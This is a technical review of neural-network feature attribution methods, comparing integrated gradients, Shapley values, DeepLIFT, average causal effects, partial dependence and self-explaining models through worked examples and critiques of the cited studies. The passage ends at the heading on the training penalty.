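In a product of powers, integrated gradients divide the output in proportion to the exponents, and Shapley values divide it equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take the extreme case $a^{100}b$, where integrated gradients give $a$ 100/101 of the output, and they find the equal split naive. But the equal split has some justification, because returning either feature to zero removes the entire output, so the two matter equally on that test. The exponents matter if one thinks of the features as growing together from the baseline.

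The minimum is harder to judge. At every point on the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$, $a$ is the smaller number and determines the output, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $a$. But the output would also have been 0 without $b$. Sundararajan and colleagues, who gave the example, concede that preferring one method's answer to the other's is somewhat subjective.

Economists faced the same choice when they studied how to divide the cost of a shared project, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) brings two of their axioms to machine learning. The first, demand monotonicity, requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers its score. Shapley values satisfy this and integrated gradients don't. For example, if the model is $\min(a, b)$ and $b = 1$, raising $a$ from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the output from 0.9 to 1. The Shapley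 value of $a$ rises from 0.45 to 0.5, but its integrated-gradients score falls from 0.9 to 0 because $a$ is no longer the smaller number. The second axiom, proportionality, requires that when a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values. In the last row of the table, integrated gradients satisfy this, with scores of 18 and 9 for the values 2 and 1, but Shapley values don't.

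How much this matters for fitted models is uncertain. In a small simulation study, Feng and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 10,000 cases from each of two known functions. Integrated gradients and Shapley values should agree exactly for a purely additive function, but they differed slightly on the fitted network, which only approximates that function. The gaps were larger but still moderate when the function included interactions such as $\max(x_5, x_6)$. Feng and colleagues prefer Shapley values for tabular data because many models for such data are collections of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and so has no useful derivative to integrate.

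### Passing the output back through the layers

Other methods divide the output with local rules that work backwards through the network. The simplest is gradient × input. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) shows that gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all produce the exact Shapley values for a linear model with a zero baseline. In general, gradient × input satisfies neither completeness nor sensitivity. Its scores for $ab$ add up to twice the output, and in the saturated example its only score is $2 \times 0 = 0$.

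Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and works backward through the layers, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the features' scores add up to the output. DeepLIFT runs the network on both the actual input and a reference input. It then replaces each neuron's derivative in backpropagation with the change in the neuron's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. This ratio can be nonzero even when the neuron's input lies in a flat region, where the derivative is zero.

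Both methods give up implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks,

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$

which return the same output for every input. At $(3, 1)$ both return 1, and at the reference $(0, 0)$ both return 0. In the first network, the input of the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1/2. DeepLIFT therefore halves the contributions of 3 and −1 that arrive there, and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In the second network the ratio is 1, the contributions are 2 and −1, and these are also the scores. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

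Derivatives obey the chain rule, so they are the same however a network breaks its function into steps. Ratios of finite changes do not obey it, so scores built from them can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues object that training can arrive at either network by accident. That is a good objection if the explanation is supposed to describe the function, but a developer who wants to know how this particular network reached its answer may want the scores to reflect the steps it uses.

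### What the uniqueness theorems prove

Advocates of both main methods cite theorems that only their method satisfies certain axioms. Shapley's theorem of 1953 states that the formula above is the only rule that satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity for every list of numbers $v(S)$, one for each set of features $S$. For $ab$, the list is 0.25 for both features together and 0 for either feature alone or for none. The features are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and completeness makes each score 0.125. To prove the theorem in general, one writes any list as a weighted sum of simple lists, each of which assigns 1 to every set that contains all the members of some group of features and 0 to every other set. Symmetry, dummy and completeness determine the scores for each simple list, and linearity allows these scores to be added with the same weights.

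The theorem takes the list $v(S)$ as given. Replacing missing features in a different way gives a different list and different Shapley values, and the theorem applies equally to both lists. Symmetry is also a stronger requirement here than in the axioms for integrated gradients. For $\min(a, b)$ at $(1, 3)$, the list is 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the features count as interchangeable even though $b$ is three times $a$.

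*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) derives the uniqueness of Shapley values from three conditions: completeness, a monotonicity condition, and a score of zero for features that never make a difference. As stated, these conditions aren't enough. Always changing $a$ before $b$ also satisfies all three but gives $a$ and $b$ scores of 0 and 0.25 for the product, so symmetry must also be an assumption.

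The original argument for integrated gradients had gaps too. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods, which integrate the derivative along some path, satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They also claimed that the straight path is the only one that preserves symmetry. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gave counterexamples to the first claim. Lerma and Lucas had already found counterexamples to the second, using paths that are straight when two features have equal starting values and equal ending values, but bend otherwise.

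Lundstrom and Razaviyayn present the corrected version. The first claim needs one more axiom: if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output, no score is negative. A method that satisfies this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy must be an average over paths on which no feature reverses direction. Integrated gradients uses one such path, and Shapley values average over $n!$ of them.

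To single out the straight path, they add affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature changes units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The idea of the proof is to rescale every feature so that it starts at 0 and ends at 1. All features then have equal values at both ends, so by symmetry they must rise together along a straight line. Undoing the rescaling keeps the line straight.

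This result compares integrated gradients only with other methods that use a single path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove three characterisations among baseline attribution methods in general:

- Integrated gradients are the only method with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, the axiom about negative scores, and proportionality.
- They are the only method with completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetric monotonicity. The last means that if the output is never steeper in feature $i$ than in feature $j$ between the baseline and the input, $i$ gets no more credit than $j$ per unit of change. ReLU networks need either a version of this axiom that works at kinks or the axiom about negative scores in addition.
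- For smooth functions that equal their Taylor series, they are the only method that divides products of powers in proportion to the exponents and whose scores for better and better Taylor approximations approach the scores for the function itself.

The mathematics is sound, but each of these results relies on an assumption that excludes Shapley values: a single path, proportionality, symmetric monotonicity or division by exponents. A user choosing between the methods would first have to be persuaded of that assumption. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists. They treat the less common axioms as a guide to when integrated gradients are preferable, which seems the right way to use them. None of the axioms concerns how well the scores predict the effect of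 changing a feature, and an impossibility theorem limits how well complete and linear methods can predict it.

### How often the methods disagree in practice

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied whether people who use the methods encounter these differences. They first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. Almost all of them thought raw scores from different methods could not be compared, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures of agreement.

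They then compared six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature sets, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for altered copies of the input. The comparison used records of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each (the COMPAS dataset), 1,000 loan applications with twenty features each, news sentences and photographs.

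On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but agreement between methods from different pairs was consistently poor. We would expect this from the definitions, because the first pair measures sensitivity, while both methods in the second pair multiply a slope by the feature's distance from a baseline. With a zero baseline, a feature whose value is 0 therefore gets no credit, however steeply the output changes with it. Sampling error can't explain the pattern in the defendants' records, because KernelSHAP evaluated all 128 subsets of the seven features.

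For the news classifier, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the eleven top words in the same position. This measure is strict, because moving every word down by one place reduces it to zero. For photographs, the result depended on the size of the features. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of the picture, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Because the results vary so widely, the median below 0.5 that Sarpong and Commey cite for this study is a poor guide to any particular pair of methods.

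Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement grows with model complexity because each method then misses the true explanation in a different way. This assumes that there is a single true explanation. The agreement within pairs of related methods fits better with the methods measuring different things, although both effects may be present.

In a final experiment, another 25 people compared conflicting explanations of predictions about defendants. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was an option, and gradient × input 7% of the time. They often cited a method's theory or publication date, a match with their intuition, or a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, 12 (86%) relied on personal rules of thumb or had no way of resolving them. The paper uses this 86% as its headline figure, but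 it is a rough estimate because it comes from only 14 people.

*Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) applied similar measures to models that summarise text. Attention weights and DeepLIFT put 75% of pairs of features in the same order, while attention weights and LIME did so for 54%, compared with the 50% expected from random orders. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the network so that its explanations agree. But this agreement is a property of the new network and wouldn't show which method was right about the old one. Training could produce it by making the network more nearly linear, for example, since the methods coincide on linear models.

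### Five choices behind the scores

Sarpong and Commey argue in a July 2026 survey that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Every method that divides an output depends on one or more of five choices. Shapley values depend on a value function, which defines the model's output when only some features are present. Integrated gradients need a reference input to compare with and a path from it to the actual input. LIME needs a perturbation distribution, which determines the altered copies of the input it learns from. LRP and DeepLIFT need a conservation rule, which specifies what they preserve as they pass the output back through the layers.

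The table of small functions supports the claim. For $ab^2$, the scores differ even with the same model, input and baseline, because integrated gradients follows the diagonal and Shapley values follow the edges. *GRANITE* (2026) gives a shorter list, tracing disagreement between methods with the same aim to how they fill in missing features and how they treat joint effects of features. Even a feature that enters the model linearly can get different scores if it depends statistically on the others.

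Sarpong and Commey conclude that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. This goes a little too far, since a user with a definite purpose often has grounds for a choice. Someone who wants to know the effect of a tiny change, for example, should use the gradient whatever its axioms. They also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that publish attributions, which covers the assumptions behind the scores. A reader who knows the path and the baseline can work out why one study reports 0.042 for $a$ in $ab^2$ and another reports 0.0625, but still needs a reason to prefer one of them.

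## Average causal effects: setting one feature and averaging over the rest

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give a feature a score that depends on the values of the other features in the input being explained. Chattopadhyay and colleagues regard this as a bias. They want the score for $a = 0.5$ to describe how setting $a$ to 0.5 affects the output in general, whatever the value of $b$, so they average over $b$.

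### The objection to explaining one input at a time

Gradients and occlusion, which covers part of an image and measures how the output changes, are for Chattopadhyay and colleagues two versions of one quantity, the individual causal effect. For an input $u$ it is

$$f(u_1, \ldots, u_{i-1}, \alpha, u_{i+1}, \ldots, u_n) - f(u).$$

Occlusion sets $\alpha$ to some neutral value. Interactions with the other features can hide how much feature $i$ matters. For example, changing $a$ has no effect on the product $ab$ when $b = 0$.

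They also give the example of a product of two factors at $(5, 1000)$, where the derivatives are 1,000 and 5. In their view, the factor of 1,000 contributes more to the output of 5,000, so the gradient ranks the factors in the wrong order. This example is weak because raising the smaller factor by one adds 1,000 to the output, and setting either factor to 0 removes all 5,000.

Their objection to integrated gradients uses $y = ab$ again, with baseline $(2, 2)$. The scores of $a$ and $b$ are about 3.5 and 7.5 for the input $(3, 5)$, and about 51 and 245 for $(3, 100)$. The score of $a$ is almost fifteen times as large for the second input, even though $a$ and its baseline are unchanged. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this misleading, because the change in the output between the two inputs comes entirely from $b$.

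Raising $a$ from 2 to 3 adds $b$ to the output, so the score for $a$ is the average of $b$ along the path from $(2, 2)$. That average is 3.5 on the path to $(3, 5)$ and 51 on the path to $(3, 100)$. Integrated gradients compare each input with $(2, 2)$, not with the other input, and the extra unit of $a$ adds more to the output when $b$ is large. Someone who wants to know why the output is 300 would want the score to reflect that. The example therefore shows that the score is local, which is a fault only for someone who wants a general score.

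### A curve for each feature

For a feature with two values, the average causal effect (ACE) is the mean output when someone sets the feature to 1, minus the mean output when someone sets it to 0. A continuous feature has no such natural pair of values. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare each value $\alpha$ with the average over the feature's whole range, from $l$ to $h$:

$$\text{ACE}_i(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] - \frac{1}{h - l}\int_l^h \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(x_i = t)]\, dt.$$

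All settings are weighted equally, on the assumption that nothing is known about which interventions are likely. A user who knows this can change the weights, or compare with a single reference value instead. If the mean output is the same for every setting of the feature, the ACE is 0 everywhere.

The result is a curve over $\alpha$, and its value at the feature's actual value is the score for one input. Suppose that in the product example $a$ and $b$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 100. Setting $a = 3$ gives a mean output of $3 \times 50 = 150$. The average over all settings of $a$ is 2,500, so the ACE of $a$ is $150 - 2{,}500 = -2{,}350$ for both inputs.

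| Input | Integrated gradients, $a$ and $b$ | ACE, $a$ and $b$ | Output minus mean output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 3.5 and 7.5 | −2,350 and −2,250 | −2,485 |
| (3, 100) | 51 and 245 | −2,350 and 2,500 | −2,200 |

The score of $a$ no longer depends on $b$, as intended. But the ACE scores don't add up to any of the values in the last column. The gap is $(a - 50)(b - 50)$, the part of the output that depends on both factors jointly, and averaging over either factor removes it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept this because they think completeness is irrelevant to a causal measure. They want to measure the strength of each feature's influence, not split the output.

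### Computing the curve

The direct way to compute the mean output is to run the model on every row of the training data with the feature set to $\alpha$. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reject this method because it is slow and because they expect the estimate to vary too much when there are many features. Slowness is a good reason if the dataset is large. The concern about variance is less convincing, since the error of a sample mean depends on the spread of the output and the number of rows. With 10,000 independent rows, the error is about a hundredth of the output's standard deviation, however many features there are.

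They use a Taylor expansion instead. Let $\mu$ be the average input, with entry $i$ replaced by $\alpha$. Near $\mu$,

$$f(x) \approx f(\mu) + \nabla f(\mu)^T (x - \mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - \mu)^T H (x - \mu),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $\mu$. Averaging over $x$ removes the middle term, because $x - \mu$ averages to zero, and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] \approx f(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} H_{jk}\, \text{Cov}(x_j, x_k).$$

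The covariances come from the training data, except that every covariance involving feature $i$ becomes 0, since a feature held at $\alpha$ doesn't vary.

The function $ab^2$, with both features uniform on $[-1, 1]$, illustrates the effect of the covariance term. At $a = \alpha$ and $b = 0$ the output is 0. The second derivative in $b$ is $2\alpha$ and the variance of $b$ is 1/3, so the estimate is half their product, $\alpha/3$, which equals the true mean. For $ab^4$, the second derivative at $b = 0$ is 0, so the estimate is 0 for every $\alpha$, while the correct mean is $\alpha/5$.

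The expansion also assumes that the network is smooth, and many networks aren't. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces joined at kinks, so the second derivatives of its logits are 0 almost everywhere. The covariance term then disappears, and the estimated average is just the output with every other feature at its mean. For example, let $f(a, b) = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, again with both features uniform on $[-1, 1]$. With $b$ at its mean of 0, the output is 0 for every $a$, so the estimated ACE of $a$ is 0 everywhere. The correct ACE at $a = 0.8$ is about 0.12, because the ReLU is active when $b$ is above 0.2. If the output is a probability, the softmax adds some curvature, but the expansion still ignores the kinks inside the network.

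Computing all of $H$ takes a lot of computation for images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead split the covariance matrix into its principal directions and measure the curvature along each one, using only the outputs at $\mu$ and at points a tiny step to either side. On a network with four hidden layers that classifies handwritten digits, this reduced the time per computation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds, and the result agreed almost perfectly with the exact second-order term. Testing the Taylor expansion itself would require comparing the result with the average over real inputs.

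The last step fits a polynomial, which they call a causal regressor, to the estimates at evenly spaced values of $\alpha$. Bayesian model selection picks the degree. Integrating the polynomial gives the baseline, and evaluating new values of $\alpha$ then takes almost no computation. The fit also gives a variance, and they advise computing more points where it is large. But a small variance does not rule out the errors above, because the polynomial is fitted to the Taylor estimates and can match wrong ones closely.

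### Irises, sequences and a bad landing

The simplest experiment used the Iris dataset of petal and sepal measurements for three iris species. The curves showed small petals favouring *setosa*, medium ones *versicolor* and large ones *virginica*. A decision tree trained on the same data split petal width at matching thresholds. This agreement is reassuring, but the data are so simple that most methods would find the pattern. The network also used ReLU activations, so the smoothness assumption didn't hold.

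A test on artificial sequences is more informative because it includes a check on the network. Each sequence had ten to fifteen numbers. The first three were close to 1 in one class and close to −1 in the other, and the rest were noise around 0. A recurrent network with a single hidden GRU unit learned to tell the classes apart with 98.94% accuracy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues then replaced each of the three informative inputs in turn with noise around 0 and counted how many of a million predictions changed.

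| Input replaced | ACE | Integrated gradients | Predictions changed | Average test error (0.01059 with nothing replaced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1,956 | 0.01068 |
| Second | 0.72 | 0.28 | 9 | 0.01072 |
| Third | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.01059 |

The paper emphasises the third input. The designers of the task would expect it to matter, but the network ignored it. ACE gave it a score of 0, while integrated gradients gave it 0.2. This favours ACE, but the paper sets all negative scores to 0 before displaying them, so ACE's original score may have been below 0.

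ACE does less well on the other two inputs. It ranks the second higher, although replacing the first changed over 200 times as many predictions. Integrated gradients rank them in the right order. However, the average test error rose slightly more for the second input, which supports ACE's ranking. This error can't be the share of wrong predictions over the same million sequences, because the nine predictions that changed for the second input could raise that share by at most 0.000009, and the reported rise is 0.00013. Even 1,956 changes are only 0.2% of the predictions, so the network barely depends on any one of these inputs alone, probably because they all carry the same information. This makes the experiment a poor test of how to rank them.

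Chattopadhyay and colleagues blame the 0.2 on correlations between the inputs. But integrated gradients depend only on the network, the input and the baseline, so correlations in the data could affect them only through what the network learned from those correlations.

For a real application, they trained a recurrent network on flight recordings published by NASA. In one flight, a slippery runway kept the pilot from braking in time, and the aircraft accelerated sharply after touchdown. They used ACE to examine what had influenced the network's output for sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown. ACE highlighted acceleration, pitch and roll over the preceding seven seconds, which matched the official report. It showed no clear structure for a normal flight, while the integrated-gradients maps for the two flights looked much alike. However, the maps were compared by eye for only two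 flights, and a map can match what happened on the runway without correctly describing the network.

The cleanest check used an image generator with ten switches that select a digit from 0 to 9 and ten continuous settings that control its appearance. The ACE of each switch was positive at the pixels where its digit appears. Two of the settings controlled rotation and size, and the others had no visible effect, which anyone could confirm by changing a setting and looking at the picture. The generator draws its continuous settings independently, so they satisfied the independence assumption by design. Chattopadhyay and colleagues computed these averages by sampling instead of using the Taylor expansion.

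### Opposite effects cancel

In the product $f(a, b) = ab$ with both features uniform on $[-1, 1]$, setting $a$ to 0.5 gives a mean output of $0.5 \times \mathbb{E}[b] = 0$. Every other setting of $a$ also gives 0, so the ACE of $a$ is 0 everywhere, and by symmetry so is the ACE of $b$, even though $a$ and $b$ fully determine the output. Raising $a$ raises the output when $b$ is positive and lowers it by the same amount when $b$ is negative, so the effects cancel in the average.

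ACE fails sensitivity here, as Sundararajan and colleagues define it, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues list sensitivity among the axioms that ACE satisfies. Moving from $(0, 0.5)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$ changes only $a$ and raises the output from 0 to 0.25, but $a$ scores 0. That score also depends on the background distribution. If $b$ ranged from 0 to 1 instead, the ACE of $a$ at 0.5 would be 0.25.

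Statisticians knew about this problem long before 2019, because they already used the ACE curve under another name. In 2001 Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot, which shows a model's mean output as one feature varies and the others follow the background distribution. When the inputs don't cause one another, this mean is $\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(x_i = \alpha)]$, so the ACE is the partial dependence curve shifted vertically to average 0. Partial dependence plots offered this global view of a model eighteen years before Chattopadhyay and colleagues wrote that no other attribution method did.

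Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, show the cancellation in a fitted model. They generated 1,000 cases from

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}[X_3 \geq 0] + \text{noise},$$

with all three features uniform on $[-1, 1]$. The slope in $X_2$ is 5 when $X_3$ is at least 0 and −5 otherwise. A model made of many small decision trees learned this, but its partial dependence curve for $X_2$ was practically flat.

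Instead of averaging, Goldstein and colleagues draw one curve per case, varying only the feature of interest and keeping the other features at that case's values. For $ab$, the curves are straight lines through the origin with slopes from −1 to 1, and the flat line is their average. Goldstein and colleagues also subtract from each curve its value at a common starting point, to make diverging curves easier to see. If one subtracts the value at the case's actual input instead, each point on the curve is an individual causal effect. This is the quantity that Chattopadhyay and colleagues set out to replace, computed here for many inputs.

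In a model of Boston housing prices, the partial dependence on the age of the homes was nearly flat, but the individual curves rose with age in districts where homes had many rooms and fell in districts where they had few. The differences were as large as 14% of the range of prices. Goldstein and colleagues also plot the standard deviation of the slopes at each value of the feature. For $ab$, this standard deviation is 0.58 at every value of $a$, while the average slope is 0. Reporting it beside the ACE would warn readers that the feature has effects that cancel out in the average.

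### When the curve describes the world

Zhao and Hastie, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that partial dependence has exactly the same formula as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard way to estimate the effect of an intervention from observational data. If $y$ is the real outcome and $x_C$ the other recorded variables, the adjustment is

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] = \int \mathbb{E}[y \mid x_i = \alpha, x_C]\; p(x_C)\, dx_C.$$

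Replacing the true conditional mean with the model's prediction gives the partial dependence curve. The curve can then estimate what would happen if someone changed the real property, not just its recorded value.

*PDP and Causal Interpretation* summarises three conditions set by Zhao and Hastie. The model must approximate the real relationship closely, the analyst must know the field well enough to draw a causal diagram and show that the other features satisfy the back-door criterion, and there must be a way to visualise the result. The back-door criterion is the hardest to meet, and accuracy on test data cannot establish it. It requires that none of the other features be a consequence of $x_i$, and that together they block every path that links $x_i$ to the outcome through an arrow into $x_i$, such as a path through a common cause.

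None of this is necessary if the question is only about the model and the features are its actual inputs, but it is necessary when the features are larger units. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* objects that causal explanations of image models usually work with single pixels, from which a person learns little about how to change the model's behaviour. With more meaningful units, such as the shape of a beak, something unrecorded may influence both the unit and the prediction. For example, the kind of bird affects both the beak and the plumage, and the model may be using the plumage.

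### Inputs that cause one another

The back-door criterion requires that none of the other features be consequences of $x_i$, but real datasets often contain such features. *Causal Dependence Plots* considers a model that predicts graduates' starting salaries from parental income and school funding, where income also affects funding. A partial dependence curve for income keeps funding at its recorded values, and it can look qualitatively different from a curve in which funding changes in response to income.

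Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, whose team includes one of the designers of ACE, make the same point about neural networks. In an ordinary network no input feeds into another, so ACE can only find direct effects. Let $Z(x)$ be the values that the consequences of $x_i$ take when $x_i = x$, and let $x^*$ be a reference value. Averaging over all remaining features, they define

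$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x, Z(x^*))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x^*, Z(x^*))\big],$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x^*, Z(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x^*, Z(x^*))\big].$$

The direct effect of a feature is the change in the model's output when that feature changes but the features it influences are held fixed. The indirect effect is the change in output when the feature itself is held fixed but the features it influences change as if it had changed. Suppose a model predicts income as $s + 2e$, where $s$ is a person's social background and $e$ is education, and education depends on background as $e = 3s$. Raising $s$ from 0 to 1 has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 6. The ACE of $s$, measured from $s = 0$, is also 1. The distinction matters for fairness, since one may accept an influence of background that passes through education but object to a direct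 one.

Reddy and colleagues also state that the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. That is true of this linear model but not in general. A counterexample is the product $ab$, where $a$ causes $b$ and $b = a$. Raising $a$ from 0 to 0.5 has a direct effect of $0.5 \times 0 = 0$ and an indirect effect of $0 \times 0.5 = 0$, but the total effect is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

To measure indirect effects, the method uses a network with extra links between its inputs, following a causal diagram that the user supplies. Training alternates between two phases. In one, the network learns from the recorded inputs as usual. In the other, it receives only the features that no other input causes, computes the rest through the links, and is penalized when the computed values differ from the recorded ones. The method assumes that no unrecorded variable influences two of the recorded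 ones. ACE allows such hidden common causes but assumes that no input causes another.

They compared the estimated total effects with effects computed from the data by adjustment. The table shows the root-mean-square error, averaged over features.

| Data | Integrated gradients | ACE | Network with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Fuel economy of cars | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
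| Lung cancer | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Protein signalling | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

The clearest evidence comes from one feature in the synthetic data that affects the outcome only through other features. Its error fell from 0.09 with ACE to 0.04, and removing the feature's links raised it back to 0.08. The other results are less certain. The result for lung cancer varied by 0.33 between runs, and for the cars Reddy and colleagues drew the causal diagram themselves and asked GPT-3.5 to check it. The error is also measured against the effect in the world, while ACE describes what a trained network does, so a large error needn't mean that ACE described its network wrongly.

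Reddy and colleagues also made the computation faster. For three sets of simulated flights, the original ACE procedure took between 64.5 and 176 minutes, and their fastest version took at most 3 minutes. It reuses stored statistics from similar training examples and replaces the second derivatives with products of first derivatives. This replacement is rough because a linear function's second derivatives are zero, while the products of its first derivatives are not.

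### Other meanings of the name, and interventions inside the network

Later papers don't always mean the same thing by ACE. *Contrastive ACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) keeps the 2019 definition but applies it to features that a network has extracted from an image. It adds a training penalty that pushes images of the same class towards similar ACE scores and images of different classes towards different ones. This is meant to help the model handle unfamiliar kinds of images.

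Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024), in *Neural Networks Decoded*, use the name ACE for a different quantity. They replace some features of an input with a baseline value, turn the output of a group of layers into a probability distribution, and use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and positive otherwise, to measure how far the distribution has moved. Their ACE is the average of this divergence, weighted by the absolute size of the change in output. As written, it can't be negative, although they say that it captures the direction of an effect as well as its size. Opposite effects therefore can't cancel, and a feature whose ACE is 0 under the 2019 definition can have a large ACE under this one.

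In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues (2024) intervene on the network's connections instead of its inputs. A path intervention multiplies the weights leading out of one hidden unit by a factor $\beta$, where 0 cuts the connections and 0.5 halves their weights. They measure how the logits change over many images of one class, and use a t-test at the 5% level to decide whether the average change differs from zero. If cutting a unit's connections significantly lowers the logit for that class, they call the unit critical. They work backwards from the output, cutting at each layer only the connections that lead to units already found critical. This gives a graph of critical units for each class, from which they also derive maps over the image.

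They call the method robust in two senses. One is that the choice of $\beta$ hardly matters. In 1,000 runs with factors from about 0.01 to 0.5, between 98% and 100% of the units that ever appeared in a graph appeared every time. This is not very surprising. The t-statistic stays the same if every effect shrinks by the same proportion, so the same units will pass the test wherever the logits respond roughly in proportion to the weights.

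The other sense is that the maps change little when someone adds noise to the image. Ahmad and colleagues measured how much small perturbations could change each method's explanation at most, and their method had the smallest change of those compared on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Part of that stability comes from the design, since the graph is the same for every image of a class and only the activity in it varies. In a test that removes an image's highest-scoring regions and measures how the prediction changes, their maps did about as well as the others on ImageNet, so the method improved stability there but not accuracy.

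Ahmad and colleagues confirmed that the critical units matter to the network. Disabling fewer than 20% of them drastically reduced accuracy on the relevant class, and even disabling half of them affected at most 3.8% of the network's units on average. However, the t-test concerns an average, so a unit that helps with half the images of a class and hurts equally with the other half would appear irrelevant. Cutting connections can also put the later layers into states that they never reach in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this risk for common interventions on a network's internal states in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Ahmad and colleagues tested only convolutional image classifiers and left transformers, the architecture behind language models, to future work.

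## Self-explaining models: predictions computed as a sum of stated contributions

Gradients, Shapley values and average causal effects all describe a network after training. Supporters of self-explaining models regard this as guesswork and want the explanation to be part of the computation. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that standard training rewards correct predictions but not the kinds of properties attribution methods rely on, such as internal variables that match human ideas, sensible responses to a missing word, and outputs that stay nearly linear around an input. The methods may still work on a given network, but the user often can't tell whether they have. Madsen and colleagues add that a feature can get scores of opposite sign in two networks with almost the same accuracy, so even a correct explanation may describe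 something that arose by chance in one training run.

Madsen and colleagues propose choosing the parts of the explanation in advance and training a model that computes its output from them. Anyone can then read each part's contribution directly from the computation, without estimating it. This only partly solves the problem of explanations varying between training runs, because a second run uses the same parts but can give them different contributions. The researchers also have a commercial interest in this argument, since they work for Guide Labs, which builds a language model of this kind, Steerling-8B, and offers it to users.

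### From linear regression to a self-explaining network

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) starts from linear regression, $f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i x_i + \theta_0$, which is easy to interpret because each feature has its own constant effect. The paper then generalizes this model one step at a time.

The first step lets the coefficients depend on the input, so that $f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, x_i$, where a deep network computes $\theta(x)$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that with this change alone, the model is almost as flexible as any deep network and no easier to understand. Many different sets of coefficients would also give the same output.

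The second step replaces raw features with concepts:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x).$$

Here $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly concept $i$ is present, $\theta_i(x)$ is its weight for this particular input, and their product is its contribution. An expert can define the concepts, such as how irregular the tissue in a scan looks, or a second network can learn them. The last step allows other ways of combining the contributions than plain addition, $f(x) = g(\theta_1(x)h_1(x), \ldots, \theta_k(x)h_k(x))$, under five conditions:

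- The function $g$ is monotone and treats the contributions separately, without interactions between them.
- Raising a contribution never lowers the output.
- The coefficients change slowly. Around every input $x_0$ there is a neighbourhood in which $\|\theta(x) - \theta(x_0)\| \le L\,\|h(x) - h(x_0)\|$ for some constant $L$.
- A person can interpret each $h_i(x)$.
- The number of concepts, $k$, is small.

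Plain addition satisfies the first two conditions, and whether the last two hold depends on the application. The third is weak because $L$ can be as large as necessary and can differ from input to input, so any smooth coefficient network meets it when the concepts are the raw features. In practice, keeping the coefficients steady requires a penalty during training.

### The penalty and its limits

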